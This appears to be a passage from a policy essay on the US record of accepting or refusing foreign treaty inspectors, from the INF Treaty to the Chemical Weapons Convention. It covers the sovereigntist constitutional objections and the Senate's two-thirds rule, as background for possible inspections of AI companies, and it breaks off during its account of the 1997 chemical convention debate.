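# Why the United States resists multilateral inspection, and what that implies for foreign inspectors at AI companies

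## The record: what the United States has accepted, limited and refused

In an on-site inspection, outside officials visit a facility to check that a government is keeping a commitment. Since the 1980s the United States has pressed other countries to accept these inspections and has opened its own missile plants and nuclear bases to Soviet and Russian inspectors. It has also admitted staff from two international agencies, on terms that limit what they may see, and turned down two agreements that would have brought in more inspectors.

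The same issue now arises for artificial intelligence. After talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, in November 2026, Donald Trump said the two had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). An agreement with real limits would need a way to check them, and one option is to send foreign inspectors to AI companies and the data centers where they train their systems. No treaty yet provides for that, so most of the evidence about how the United States would respond comes from weapons treaties.

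### How inspections work

Governments can verify a good deal of treaty compliance without sending inspectors abroad. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides collected most of the information they needed with their own satellites and remote sensors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalog of treaties for members of Congress. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see how many warheads are inside a missile's nose, which is the kind of thing inspectors check.

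In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a site that the host has declared, either on a regular cycle or to confirm figures the host has reported. In a short-notice inspection, they choose a site from an agreed list and announce their choice late, so that the host has little time to move anything. In a challenge inspection, another party to the treaty names a site it suspects, declared or not, and inspectors go there at short notice. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) explains that during a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may watch every entry point of the facility for the whole visit, to make sure that nobody carries weapons out while the inspectors are busy elsewhere.

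Managed access rules let a host protect secrets unrelated to its commitment, for instance by covering equipment or limiting the inspectors' route. Under New START, the 2010 successor to START I, Russian inspectors at an American base could look into the open front section of a missile, where the warheads were under shrouds. They could count the warheads, which the treaty limited, but learn little about their design. The chemical convention leaves more to negotiation during the inspection. The host may negotiate the extent of the inspectors' access, but must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

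It also matters whom the inspectors work for. In a bilateral regime they work for the other party, so each side grants access at home in exchange for access abroad, and either can refuse inspectors if the other does. In a multilateral regime, many states agree to admit inspectors who work for an international body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material or the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for chemicals. In return, the host receives the agency's findings about other states but cannot send its own officials to inspect them. How much those findings are worth depends on what the host's intelligence services already know.

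### From signature to law

After the United States signs a treaty, the president submits the text to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee considers it first, and two-thirds of the senators present must then vote to give "advice and consent", to which they can attach conditions. The president can then ratify the treaty, which enters into force once its own requirements are met. This often means waiting for other countries. If the treaty places duties on private companies, both houses of Congress normally also have to pass an implementing law, by ordinary majorities. The chemical convention went through all of these steps. It opened for signature in January 1993, the Senate consented on April 24, 1997, and the convention took effect five days later. The implementing law, which limited inspectors' access and set procedures for search warrants, followed eighteen months later. A treaty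 can also stall in the Senate. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States was the first country to sign, is still on the committee's calendar more than a quarter of a century after the Senate voted it down.

### Seven agreements

The table gives the core of the record. The roll call on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty comes from Voteview, a database of congressional votes (*100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586*), and most of the other entries come from the Congressional Research Service.

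| Agreement | Who inspects | Are US sites open? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1988) | Soviet, later Russian, officials | Yes, at listed missile sites, with permanent monitoring of one private plant | Senate consent 93–5; inspections ended in 2001; US withdrawal in 2019 |
| START I (1992) | Russian officials and those of other Soviet successor states | Yes, at sites with long-range nuclear forces | Senate consent October 1, 1992; in force 1994; expired December 2009 |
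| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | OPCW staff | Yes, military and industrial, within limits that US law sets | Senate consent April 24, 1997; still in force |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1999) | Staff of a test-ban organization, once the treaty is in force | No | Senate defeat, 48–51 |
| Biological Weapons Convention protocol (2001) | Staff of a proposed international body | No | Refusal by the George W. Bush administration; the convention still has no verification system |
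| Additional Protocol with the IAEA (2004) | IAEA staff | In part, under a voluntary arrangement for peaceful nuclear activities | Senate consent 2004; in force 2009 |
| New START (2010) | Russian officials | Yes, at nuclear bases, up to 18 times a year | In force 2011; inspections stopped in 2020; Russian suspension in 2023; expired February 5, 2026 |

The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles, and it was the first nuclear arms treaty with on-site inspection. It allowed each side up to 20 short-notice visits to listed sites, but not inspections anywhere at any time. The United States also gained access to more sites than it opened. The US government's International Information Programs office counted 133 declared facilities in the former Soviet Union and 31 in the United States. In the opening phase, when each side checked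 the other's declared figures, Soviet teams made 31 inspections at 21 American missile sites and related facilities, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. American teams went on to carry out at least 452 inspections, according to a fact sheet on the US inspection agency, also hosted by the federation.

The treaty also put Soviet officials at the gate of a private American company. According to National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, American negotiators in particular had insisted that each side station monitors permanently at a missile plant. They wanted to watch the plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20 missile. In return, according to the official history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States offered Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah,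 which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until 1987.

Soviet monitoring at Magna began on July 5, 1988, and ran around the clock. According to another chapter of the Federation of American Scientists history, inspectors observed or checked every vehicle that left the 185-acre site and walked its two-mile fence at random times. In an average week, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went. Hercules trained all of its employees and senior managers in the treaty and in security precautions. For nearly seven months the plant had the attention of Congress, senior officials and the press. The general in charge of the American inspection agency praised the company for its cooperation, though only, according to the history, "after a difficult start".

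Magna is the closest precedent in the record for posting foreign inspectors at an AI company, and it shows that the US government can make such an arrangement work on private property. The match is imperfect because the plant no longer made the missile in question and the Soviet team's job was to check what left through the gates. Hercules was not asked to explain its current products to a rival's engineers.

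INF inspections ended in May 2001, although American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START I until the end of 2009. START I had extended inspections to long-range missiles, submarines and bombers, and combined them with data exchanges and notifications whenever forces moved or changed. When the treaty expired in December 2009, its replacement was not ready, and for fourteen months neither country had a right to inspect the other's long-range forces.

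New START filled the gap in February 2011 with a smaller inspection system. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of one type and eight of another. The Congressional Research Service treats these as roughly equal to START I's 28, because the first type combined two procedures that the older treaty had kept separate. Cold War negotiators had assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads, since neither side would have accepted a direct count. New START went further and let inspectors check the actual number on a particular missile. Anderson and McDonald credit decades of practice, arguing that officials had learned to host inspectors safely and could therefore show them more. This explanation is plausible, and encouraging for anyone designing a new regime, but the two countries had also stopped being declared enemies by then, and the record does not show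 how much each change contributed.

The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. From July 2022 the United States invited Russian inspectors back to its nuclear bases, but Russia refused to send them or to admit American teams. Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in New START in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Washington responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors, according to *The End of New START* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one more year, without verification. Trump apparently gave no formal reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms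 Control Association responded somewhat wearily in *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026), since he had been saying similar things since 2019. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin approved in November 2026 promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. No nuclear arms treaty now gives Russian officials a right to enter an American base.

American arrangements with the IAEA are older and have drawn less attention. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear weapon states and requires every other member to place all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection, known as safeguards. The five have no such duty, but each has made a "voluntary offer" to accept safeguards on certain material and facilities in peaceful use. Washington therefore chooses which American facilities to list for safeguards, while the treaty requires them in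 countries such as Germany and Japan. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive secret weapons program in Iraq that years of routine visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives it more information and wider access. The United States has an Additional Protocol too, but as an addition to its voluntary offer.

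### What there is to explain

A general dislike of foreign inspectors cannot explain this record. The Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve the INF Treaty, which allowed Soviet monitors in Utah. The OPCW confirmed in 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and its 2026 budget request appeared to maintain support for the OPCW and for the test-ban organization's preparatory body, even though the Senate had rejected the test-ban treaty.

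Some critics in the Senate debates wanted more inspection. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, wrote in 2010 that many of New START's harshest opponents called its monitoring provisions deficient. Krepon supported the treaty and thought the complaint was hollow, so he is not a neutral judge of their motives. Still, because the treaty was reciprocal, sending more American inspectors to Russia would have meant admitting more Russian inspectors to the United States, and the opponents do not seem to have objected to that.

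The United States has accepted two multilateral inspection agreements, the chemical convention and the Additional Protocol. It has also signed a bilateral arms treaty without verification provisions, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 between George W. Bush and Putin, although Putin had said he wanted a "verifiable" agreement. The record therefore does not fully fit a rule that the United States accepts inspection by a rival and refuses it from an international body. Trump's remarks in November 2026 do fit that rule. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that he wants a new nuclear treaty with Russia and China, and that he told reporters the three leaders would discuss protecting their sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations" such as the International Criminal Court. That court can issue arrest warrants, however, which makes it a different sort of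 body from an inspectorate.

Secrecy does not explain which inspections the United States accepted either. Russian officers have counted warheads on American missiles, while biological laboratories stayed closed to international visitors. The passage of time does not explain the pattern, since the Senate consented to the chemical convention and defeated the test ban less than thirty months apart. An adequate explanation has to cover full and partial acceptances as well as refusals, and five candidates recur.

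One explanation for this record is ideological. A school of American legal thought holds that international bodies with authority on US soil threaten constitutional self-government, and its adherents have had influence in the Senate and in Republican administrations. A second is the Senate's voting rule, which lets a third of the senators plus one block a treaty that most of their colleagues support. A third is that the defense establishment tolerates inspectors where it can protect its secret programs and fights them where it cannot. A fourth is that the companies that would have to host the inspectors determine the outcome by telling Washington whether a treaty would help or hurt their business. The last is national power. A country with the best satellites and the most bargaining weight can demand inspection of others and exempt itself, and it accepts inspection mainly when an equally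 powerful country will not accept it on any other terms.

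## The sovereigntist case against foreign inspectors, and its critics

The ideological explanation starts from the claim that, in a democracy, anyone with power over citizens should answer to officials those citizens can vote out of office. An American safety inspector meets that standard because the president can dismiss the agency's head and Congress can cut its budget. An inspector from the OPCW in The Hague does not meet it, and neither would an inspector sent to an AI company by a future international body.

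The law professor Peter Spiro, who thought this argument was wrong, gave its supporters their usual name in *The New Sovereigntists* (Spiro, 2000). He described a group of academics and policy analysts who had turned an old conservative suspicion of international bodies into a legal doctrine. They believed that the United States could pick the international agreements that served it and refuse the others, and that the Constitution often obliged it to refuse. Spiro did not think they were isolationists, since they were content with trade agreements.

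### The argument in its holders' terms

John Bolton wrote the most combative version of the sovereigntist case, *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000), while at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He became the State Department's senior arms control official the following year. The paper divided the debate between "Globalists" and "Americanists" and complained that the Americanists had slept while their opponents advanced in field after field, from human rights and labor to military affairs. Bolton argued that global governance belittled popular sovereignty and constitutional government and restricted American freedom of action at home and abroad.

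Objecting to limits on a state's freedom of action is different from objecting to them on constitutional grounds. Every powerful state dislikes such limits, whatever its constitution says. Sovereigntism is hard to judge in large part because its advocates move between the two objections.

Bolton also regarded treaties as "political obligations" rather than legal ones, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2006), a magazine for American diplomats. That view somewhat weakens his case for alarm, because if Washington can stop honoring an inspection treaty whenever it likes, it can also send the inspectors home. Presumably he worried that judges and civil servants would treat the treaty as binding anyway.

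Jeremy Rabkin, a political scientist then at Cornell University, offered a more philosophical defense. He argued that a sovereign country decides for itself what its constitution requires, and that the constitution is secure only while the country keeps that power. In *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty*, he noted that in 1994 the president of the American Society of International Law had wanted to banish the word "sovereignty" from educated company. Ten years later, diplomats preparing to hand power to a new government in Iraq used it constantly. A review of one of his books from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes his main complaint that advocates of global governance leave out a legislature's power to determine its own country's law.

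This argument is serious when applied to inspectors, because the Senate approves a treaty once, but inspectors develop their practices over decades, inside an agency where Congress has no vote. The National Interest's *International Law vs. the American Constitution* compares the growth of international law with the "living Constitution" of American judges, which had the standing of a higher law but could change with the times. An inspection treaty could change in the same way, eventually allowing kinds of visits that the Senate never agreed to.

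John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley who served in the Justice Department under George W. Bush, and Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, accept more international cooperation than Bolton does. In *Taming Globalization* (2012), they argue that American institutions should mediate between international bodies and American citizens. They want treaties generally to take effect at home only after Congress passes a law, the president to control how the country interprets its international obligations, and the states to keep a role in carrying out those obligations. On this view, foreign inspectors could be acceptable if American officials controlled the terms of entry.

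The magazine Liberty gave a blunter, popular version of the argument in a discussion of Yoo's nationalism. It warned that a treaty might let an international agency inspect American chemical plants without asking Congress or obtaining US warrants. It added that libertarians, who had spent decades opposing federal power, would have to side with the nationalists if the alternative was world government. But Congress had resolved the concern about chemical plants in 1998, years before the article appeared.

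### Spiro's replies, applied to inspectors

Spiro identified three arguments in the sovereigntist literature: that international rules are vague and intrusive, that the bodies behind them are unaccountable and the rules unenforceable, and that the United States has the power, the right and sometimes the duty to opt out. He wrote mostly about human rights treaties, and some of his replies apply to inspection better than others.

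Spiro took his example of the vagueness complaint from Jack Goldsmith, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked whether a covenant against discrimination would cover weight, beauty or intelligence. Spiro answered that the Constitution's guarantee of due process was also vague when the states ratified it. Arms treaties mostly avoid this complaint because they specify sites, numbers and deadlines in detail. The charge of intrusion is harder to answer. In 1993 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that more than 10,000 American sites, many of them private, could face inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A challenge inspection could in principle reach any building in the country. Spiro replied that intrusion was nothing new, since international law had always limited how governments treat foreigners on their soil. He was right about the history,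 but rules protecting foreigners' property do not require the United States to let foreign officials into American factories.

Spiro had a better answer on accountability. Yoo had complained of international organizations "that lack American openness and accountability". Spiro agreed that there were deficits, but said member states usually controlled these organizations closely. Soon afterwards, in April 2002, the OPCW's members removed its director-general, José Bustani, at American urging and after a campaign led by Bolton. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, so it is a poor model of accountability, but it supports Spiro's point that member states had control. Washington had more influence over the inspectors' employer than sovereigntists suggested. Even so, influence over the agency's head gives a company much less recourse than being able to complain to its senator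 about a particular inspector.

Goldsmith (2008) later qualified the complaint in *Law for States*. He described a deep strain of American thought that sees international law as interference by unaccountable foreigners, and observed that constitutional law might provoke similar objections.

On enforcement, sovereigntists pointed out that governments such as Iraq's and North Korea's signed human rights treaties and ignored them. Spiro answered that nobody repeals the homicide laws because some people commit murder. For arms control, the sovereigntist point seems to support inspection, because the likelihood of cheating is the reason for having inspectors.

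Rabkin argued that the United States could opt out of treaties because it was so rich and strong that it "can afford to safeguard its sovereignty", and that other countries would adapt to it. Spiro predicted that economic globalization would "inevitably" bring the country into line. He expected foreign consumers and investors to punish American companies, as a boycott of French wine had helped persuade Jacques Chirac to back down on nuclear tests after 1995. The United States has still not joined the test ban or accepted inspectors for biological weapons, so Rabkin has been the better forecaster on inspection. Spiro also warned that a country outside a treaty loses its say in how the treaty develops, which can be true even if his forecast is wrong.

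Some of the scholars he had criticized replied that choosing among treaties was neither new nor shocking. They argued that international law gets its legitimacy from national consent, and that the power to consent implies the power to refuse. This is correct, and few of their critics would deny it. But it does not settle which treaties the United States should refuse, and it does not support the further claim that the Constitution dictates which ones.

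### Whether inspectors need a federal appointment

That further claim matters because it could defeat an inspection treaty that the president and Congress both wanted. Yoo, who made the most detailed case, acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never held a treaty provision unconstitutional, but he thought the chemical convention might be the exception.

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them, although Congress can let the president, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers without a Senate vote. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that any appointee who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is such an officer. Yoo, in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution*, applied this rule to the OPCW. Its staff choose which American sites to visit, walk through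 the plant, question employees, read records and run tests, and federal law forbids the owner to obstruct them. A federal agent with those powers would need a proper appointment, so Yoo concluded that the inspectors needed one too, but they had none and the president could not dismiss them.

The Clinton administration's Justice Department replied that the clause applies only to people who already work for the federal government. In *Buckley*, the Court had struck down the way Congress chose members of the Federal Election Commission. Yoo made the good point that, if the department was right, Congress could have avoided that ruling by handing the commission's powers to a private pressure group.

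State officials were a harder case for Yoo, because they have helped enforce federal law since the early republic without federal appointments. He replied that they answer to voters in their own states and use powers that their states gave them, while nobody at the OPCW answers to American voters.

He also conceded that some outsiders can search property without becoming federal officers. Airlines inspect luggage and utilities check their equipment under a contract or common law. Foreign inspectors could do the same if a plant's owner agreed to admit them, because their authority would come from the owner and not from federal law. Yoo recommended voluntary agreements with every facility on the inspection list, but recognized that these would not help with a challenge inspection of an unwilling company. He also suggested that inspectors could search under federal law if prosecutors could not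 use the findings against the owner.

Yoo had already offered other remedies to a Senate subcommittee in 1996, in testimony the Federalist Society published as *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997). He suggested that American officials could handle the documents and samples while the international team watched and advised, or that the president could appoint the inspectors as officers, since the Constitution does not require officers to be citizens. The OPCW's power to choose sites worried him more, but he thought Congress could deal with that by having an American judge approve each inspection. The testimony is much milder than its title, since Yoo was asking for a different implementing law and said "simple amendments" could fix the problem with the inspection teams.

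Even if Yoo is right about what the Appointments Clause means, it therefore requires a procedure. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the clause covers international inspectors. The 1998 Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act partly met his objection by providing for consent from owners, warrants from American judges and federal employees to accompany the inspectors. A strict follower of Yoo could still object that judges would rubber-stamp the OPCW's choices, which Yoo had warned against. For routine inspections, the act requires a judge to issue a warrant promptly once the government's affidavit covers a list of required points.

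### Whether inspectors need a warrant

Robert Bork, a former federal judge, argued that the chemical convention violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The implementing bill that senators considered in 1996 made warrants optional, apparently because its drafters feared that a judge might refuse one and damage other countries' trust in the treaty.

The Supreme Court had already dealt with a similar problem at home in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). An Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor had turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Court ruled for the contractor. But it made the warrant easier to get than a criminal search warrant, which requires evidence of wrongdoing. The agency could get one by showing a judge that it had picked the business under a neutral plan, such as one that spread visits across an industry. Lawyers call this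 an administrative warrant.

The 1998 act follows this approach for routine inspections. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government must obtain an administrative warrant. Its affidavit must show, among other things, that the site has a duty to report data under the act and that the OPCW selected it by the agreed method. For lower-risk plants, the OPCW selects sites at random, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site. This weighted lottery is close to the neutral plan the Court described in *Barlow's*.

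The affidavit must also show that the visit will not bring the year's total for lower-risk plants above 20, the limit set by the convention. With 10,000 such plants, inspectors would need 500 years to visit each one once. The fear of foreign officials swarming over American industry was hard to reconcile with these numbers, although the rarity of visits would do little to reassure a company selected at random.

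Challenge inspections face a much higher barrier because, if the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. The country that requested the inspection would have to supply evidence strong enough to satisfy an American judge, and that evidence might come from a spy it did not want to expose. Congress arguably set a higher standard than the Constitution demanded, since *Barlow's* also allowed administrative warrants based on specific evidence of a violation. The convention leaves some room for a refusal, since it lets a host country take account of its constitutional rules on searches as long as it does not use them to hide cheating. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how other members would react if an American judge blocked one.

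The Fourth Amendment would therefore cause little difficulty for an AI treaty built on regular visits to declared data centers. But surprise visits to a company suspected of secretly training a model would require the company's consent or good evidence against it, at least if Congress copied the 1998 act.

### Trade secrets and the powers of the states

The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so the government owes compensation if it takes one. Yoo noticed a gap in the chemical convention. If an international inspector stole a formula, the company could not sue under the law covering wrongs by federal employees, because the inspector was not one. It could not sue the inspector in state court either, because the convention gave inspectors immunity.

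Congress filled that gap without keeping inspectors out. The 1998 act lets companies bring claims against the United States for property that OPCW inspectors take and for other wrongs they commit. It also bars inspectors from seeing financial, pricing, personnel, research and patent data unless the convention requires it. Owners decide whether their own staff or the inspectors take any samples. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* also allows an agreement with a particular facility to replace the standard rules, so a company with unusual secrets can have terms written for it.

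Compensation answers the constitutional objection better than the commercial one, because a payment does not make a formula secret again. This matters even more for an AI company, whose most valuable secret may be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the company would care far more about whether inspectors could take data out of the building than about its right to sue afterward.

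The last constitutional objection concerns the states. The federal government has only the powers the Constitution lists, and some sovereigntists fear that it could use treaties to gain others. Lower courts had rejected a law protecting migratory birds that had no treaty behind it. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a later bird law because it carried out a treaty with Britain. Curtis Bradley, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued that accepting human rights treaties unconditionally would violate the limits on federal power.

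The Court returned to the issue in *Bond v. United States* (2014), which arose from the 1998 act. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act's ban on chemical weapons. All nine justices ruled for Bond. Six read the act as not covering an ordinary local assault, so they did not reconsider *Missouri v. Holland*. The other three would have ruled that Congress had no power to punish her.

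*Bond* limits how far a weapons treaty can extend into local crime, but it does little to protect a chemical plant from inspectors. Congress can regulate large manufacturers under its power over interstate commerce, with or without a treaty, and could presumably regulate companies that sell AI services across the country in the same way. States could still refuse to help with inspections. In 1997 the Court ruled that Congress cannot order state officers to run a federal program, so Congress could not require state police to escort foreign inspectors and would have to send federal agents, as the chemical act already does.

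### Limits that the Constitution did not require

The 1998 act also contains two restrictions that go well beyond these objections. The president can refuse any inspection he determines may threaten national security interests, and no sample that inspectors collect in the United States can go to a laboratory abroad.

An owner's consent or a judge's warrant would satisfy Yoo's argument with or without the president's veto and the ban on exporting samples. The ban helps protect trade secrets, but it also means that other countries must rely on tests done in the United States. The veto is broader than the ban, and it goes beyond the convention's existing protection, which let a host country shield sensitive installations during a visit.

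Defenders can point out that governments often write such exceptions into treaties. Law & Liberty, an online magazine, notes that the World Trade Organization's rules and many investment treaties contain national security exceptions that each state can invoke on its own judgment. But the parties to those agreements all accepted the exceptions, whereas Congress wrote this one for the United States alone. Any other member could claim the same right when the United States wanted to inspect it.

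The veto is the best evidence in the act that constitutional concerns were not the only motive. A careful supporter of the treaty might share the legal objection that the warrants address, but the veto reflects a judgment that protecting some facilities matters more than the treaty.

### Delegation as a use of sovereignty

Stewart Patrick, who studied global governance at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that sovereignty matters but argues that sovereigntists misunderstand it. In a Brookings chapter (2017), he went back to the 1919 debate over the League of Nations between Senator Henry Cabot Lodge and A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard. He drew from it three aims that the United States has to balance, which are authority (roughly, the Constitution's supremacy at home), autonomy (roughly, freedom to act) and influence (roughly, the ability to shape what happens to the country).

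An inspection treaty affects a country's authority, autonomy and influence differently. The United States keeps its authority, since its own officials approved the treaty and its own judges issue the warrants. It gives up some autonomy, because it has to open buildings it would rather keep closed. In return it gains influence over other countries' weapons programs. Sovereigntists tend to count the loss of autonomy as a loss of authority, and they leave out the gain in influence.

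In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Spare Us the Nationalist Defense of American Sovereignty*, Patrick argued that joining a multilateral arrangement by constitutional means expresses sovereignty. He wanted the United States to judge each treaty by its costs and benefits, "rather than groundless objections about national sovereignty".

Patrick made a similar argument in *U.S. Sovereignty at Bay?* against John Fonte of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who had warned that global governance threatened American democracy. Patrick called limited and voluntary delegation a safeguard when it helps to curb the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He added that the danger was hard to see because the United States had a long record of rejecting treaties or attaching reservations to them. Fonte could answer that people like him had produced that record. Patrick's argument is also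 weaker for a treaty that is hard to leave, or whose inspectors can gain new powers without a fresh vote, the case that worries Rabkin. Withdrawal clauses and expiry dates would largely address that worry.

Harold Koh, a former dean of Yale Law School who became the State Department's legal adviser under Barack Obama, has argued that countries mostly obey international law because their own officials, courts and legislatures absorb it into domestic law. Sovereigntists therefore saw him as a leading opponent. In 2013 Fonte, the recently retired senator Jon Kyl and the former Pentagon official Douglas Feith attacked the "transnational law movement" in *Foreign Affairs*. Opinio Juris' *Sovereigntist Alarm-Ringing in Foreign Affairs* (2013), a post on an international law blog, noted that the three treated Koh as the movement's ringleader. It also complained that they acknowledged treaties as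 the supreme law of the land without citing a single good one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act is a fair test of Koh's account, and it partly supports both him and his critics. American institutions absorbed the treaty and turned its inspection rules into a familiar legal process involving affidavits and judges, but they also changed those rules. Koh's critics fear that foreign rules will enter American law without democratic control, but here Congress had plenty of control and used it to admit the inspectors on narrower terms.

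### Cause or justification

Spiro claimed that sovereigntism "drove" the Senate's defeat of the test ban and the Clinton administration's refusal to join the International Criminal Court and the land mine treaty. That looks too strong, because Clinton's officials were not sovereigntists, and their main public reason for staying out of the land mine treaty was the defense of South Korea. Clinton also signed the court's founding treaty on December 31, 2000, within weeks of Spiro's article.

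Spiro dated the start of the academic campaign to a 1997 article by Bradley and Goldsmith, but senators had been resisting international commitments since Lodge's day. Spiro himself said that the attitude ran deep in American politics and that the surprise was its new respectability. The scholars may have given senators better arguments for votes they would have cast anyway.

The hearings on the chemical convention provide some direct evidence of this. A witness from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the subcommittee that the treaty's benefits were "chimerical", because cheats could easily violate it and other countries could stay out. He said it would leave Americans less safe and poorer. He turned to the Constitution only after making these arguments, and there he agreed almost entirely with Yoo. Since he already thought the treaty worthless, he had no reason to look for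 a warrant procedure that would save it.

If sovereigntists sincerely object to foreign inspectors because American voters can't remove them, the INF Treaty should also have met more opposition in 1988. It placed Soviet monitors at Magna, yet hardly any senators voted against it. Sovereigntists can reply that the treaty covered a short list of military and contractor sites, while the chemical convention reached thousands of ordinary businesses. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns how many private companies must admit inspectors more than whether the inspectors are accountable.

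The George W. Bush administration is a better test, because it included several sovereigntists and had a stated alternative to arms control. Its officials called for sovereign responsibility, under which each government would use its own laws and police to stop the spread of weapons. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, begun in 2003, participating countries agreed to intercept suspicious cargoes under their national authority. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, required every country to pass laws to keep such weapons away from terrorists. For biological weapons, the administration rejected international inspectors and proposed stronger national laws. It also reserved the right to disarm by force any hostile government that would not act responsibly.

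This program seems to reflect a doctrine. Officials who merely disliked one badly drafted protocol would have had little reason to build a replacement, and the one they built has few international inspectors. Bolton had a large part in the program. In 2002 he also signed the letter announcing that the United States would not join the International Criminal Court, so in that case, at least, a sovereigntist in government carried out what he had recommended at a think tank.

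But the administration did not apply the doctrine evenly. In February 2004 Bush urged the Senate to approve the Additional Protocol with the IAEA, and the Senate did so. OPCW inspections in the United States also continued. Resolution 1540 required other countries to pass certain laws, including countries that had no vote on it, and the invasion of Iraq showed little regard for national sovereignty. The administration consistently defended American autonomy, but it defended sovereignty in general only when doing so served its purposes. A government with no constitutional theory might have acted in much the same way, so it is hard to attribute the administration's conduct to the theory.

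The policy also reduced American influence. In May 2002 Bolton accused Cuba of conducting research related to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to investigate, so he could not prove the charge and Cuba could not easily disprove it.

The doctrine's effect on the terms of inspection is easier to trace. In 1996 the implementing bill left warrants optional, and Yoo told senators to require them. A bill the Senate passed in May 1997 required an administrative warrant if an owner withheld consent, and the 1998 act kept that rule. Senators had also made warrants a condition of their consent to the convention. Yoo deserves only part of the credit, because lawyers with no connection to the movement had been writing about warrants and arms inspections since the 1980s. Still, the sequence suggests that sovereigntists can get safeguards into an agreement that has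 enough support to pass, though there is much less evidence that they can defeat one without help from people who object to it on other grounds.

Their constitutional arguments have also shifted with the subject. In January 2009, days before Obama took office, Bolton and Yoo urged Congress to insist on the Senate's two-thirds vote for important international agreements. Reason's *John Yoo Worries About Presidential Presumption* pointed out that they did not object to trade deals made without that vote, but wanted it for agreements on climate change, the law of the sea and the International Criminal Court. Yoo could reply that Congress has its own power over trade and so can approve trade deals by ordinary majorities. Opinio Juris' *Yoo and Bolton Against Congressional-Executive Agreements (But See Yoo)* (2009) still warned readers to beware of "adjusted constitutional theorizing" when the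 White House changed parties.

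## The Senate's two-thirds rule

Sovereigntists need far fewer allies to stop a treaty than to stop an ordinary bill. When all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 of them, so 34 opponents can defeat it. According to the institutional explanation, the two-thirds rule accounts for much of the American record on inspection.

If senators are ranked from most to least supportive of a treaty, its approval depends on the 67th senator, rather than the 51st as under a simple majority. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so the 67th senator usually belongs to the party that likes the treaty less, and can demand concessions in return for supporting it.

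Opponents can also stop a treaty without a vote. The chair of the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to hold hearings. If the committee releases the treaty, the majority leader still has to find floor time for it. The Senate schedules most of its business by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse.

Polarization makes the rule harder to satisfy. When the parties overlapped, a president could find opposition senators who agreed with him more than some of his own party did. As the parties moved apart, the 67th vote had to come from a senator who disagreed with the president about most things and might lose a primary for helping him. Votes on arms treaties fit this pattern: only five senators opposed the INF Treaty in 1988, about half the Republicans opposed the chemical convention in 1997, and all but four Republicans opposed the test ban in 1999. But the comparison probably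 exaggerates the effect of polarization, because Ronald Reagan was a Republican asking a Democratic Senate for arms control, which Democrats tended to favor anyway, while Bill Clinton had to persuade the more skeptical party.

### The chemical convention in 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention should have passed the Senate easily. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations had negotiated it, and American law already required the government to destroy its chemical weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the chemical industry supported it. One participant called it a "no brainer", according to *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower 2008), a conference paper on the 1997 and 1999 Senate fights.

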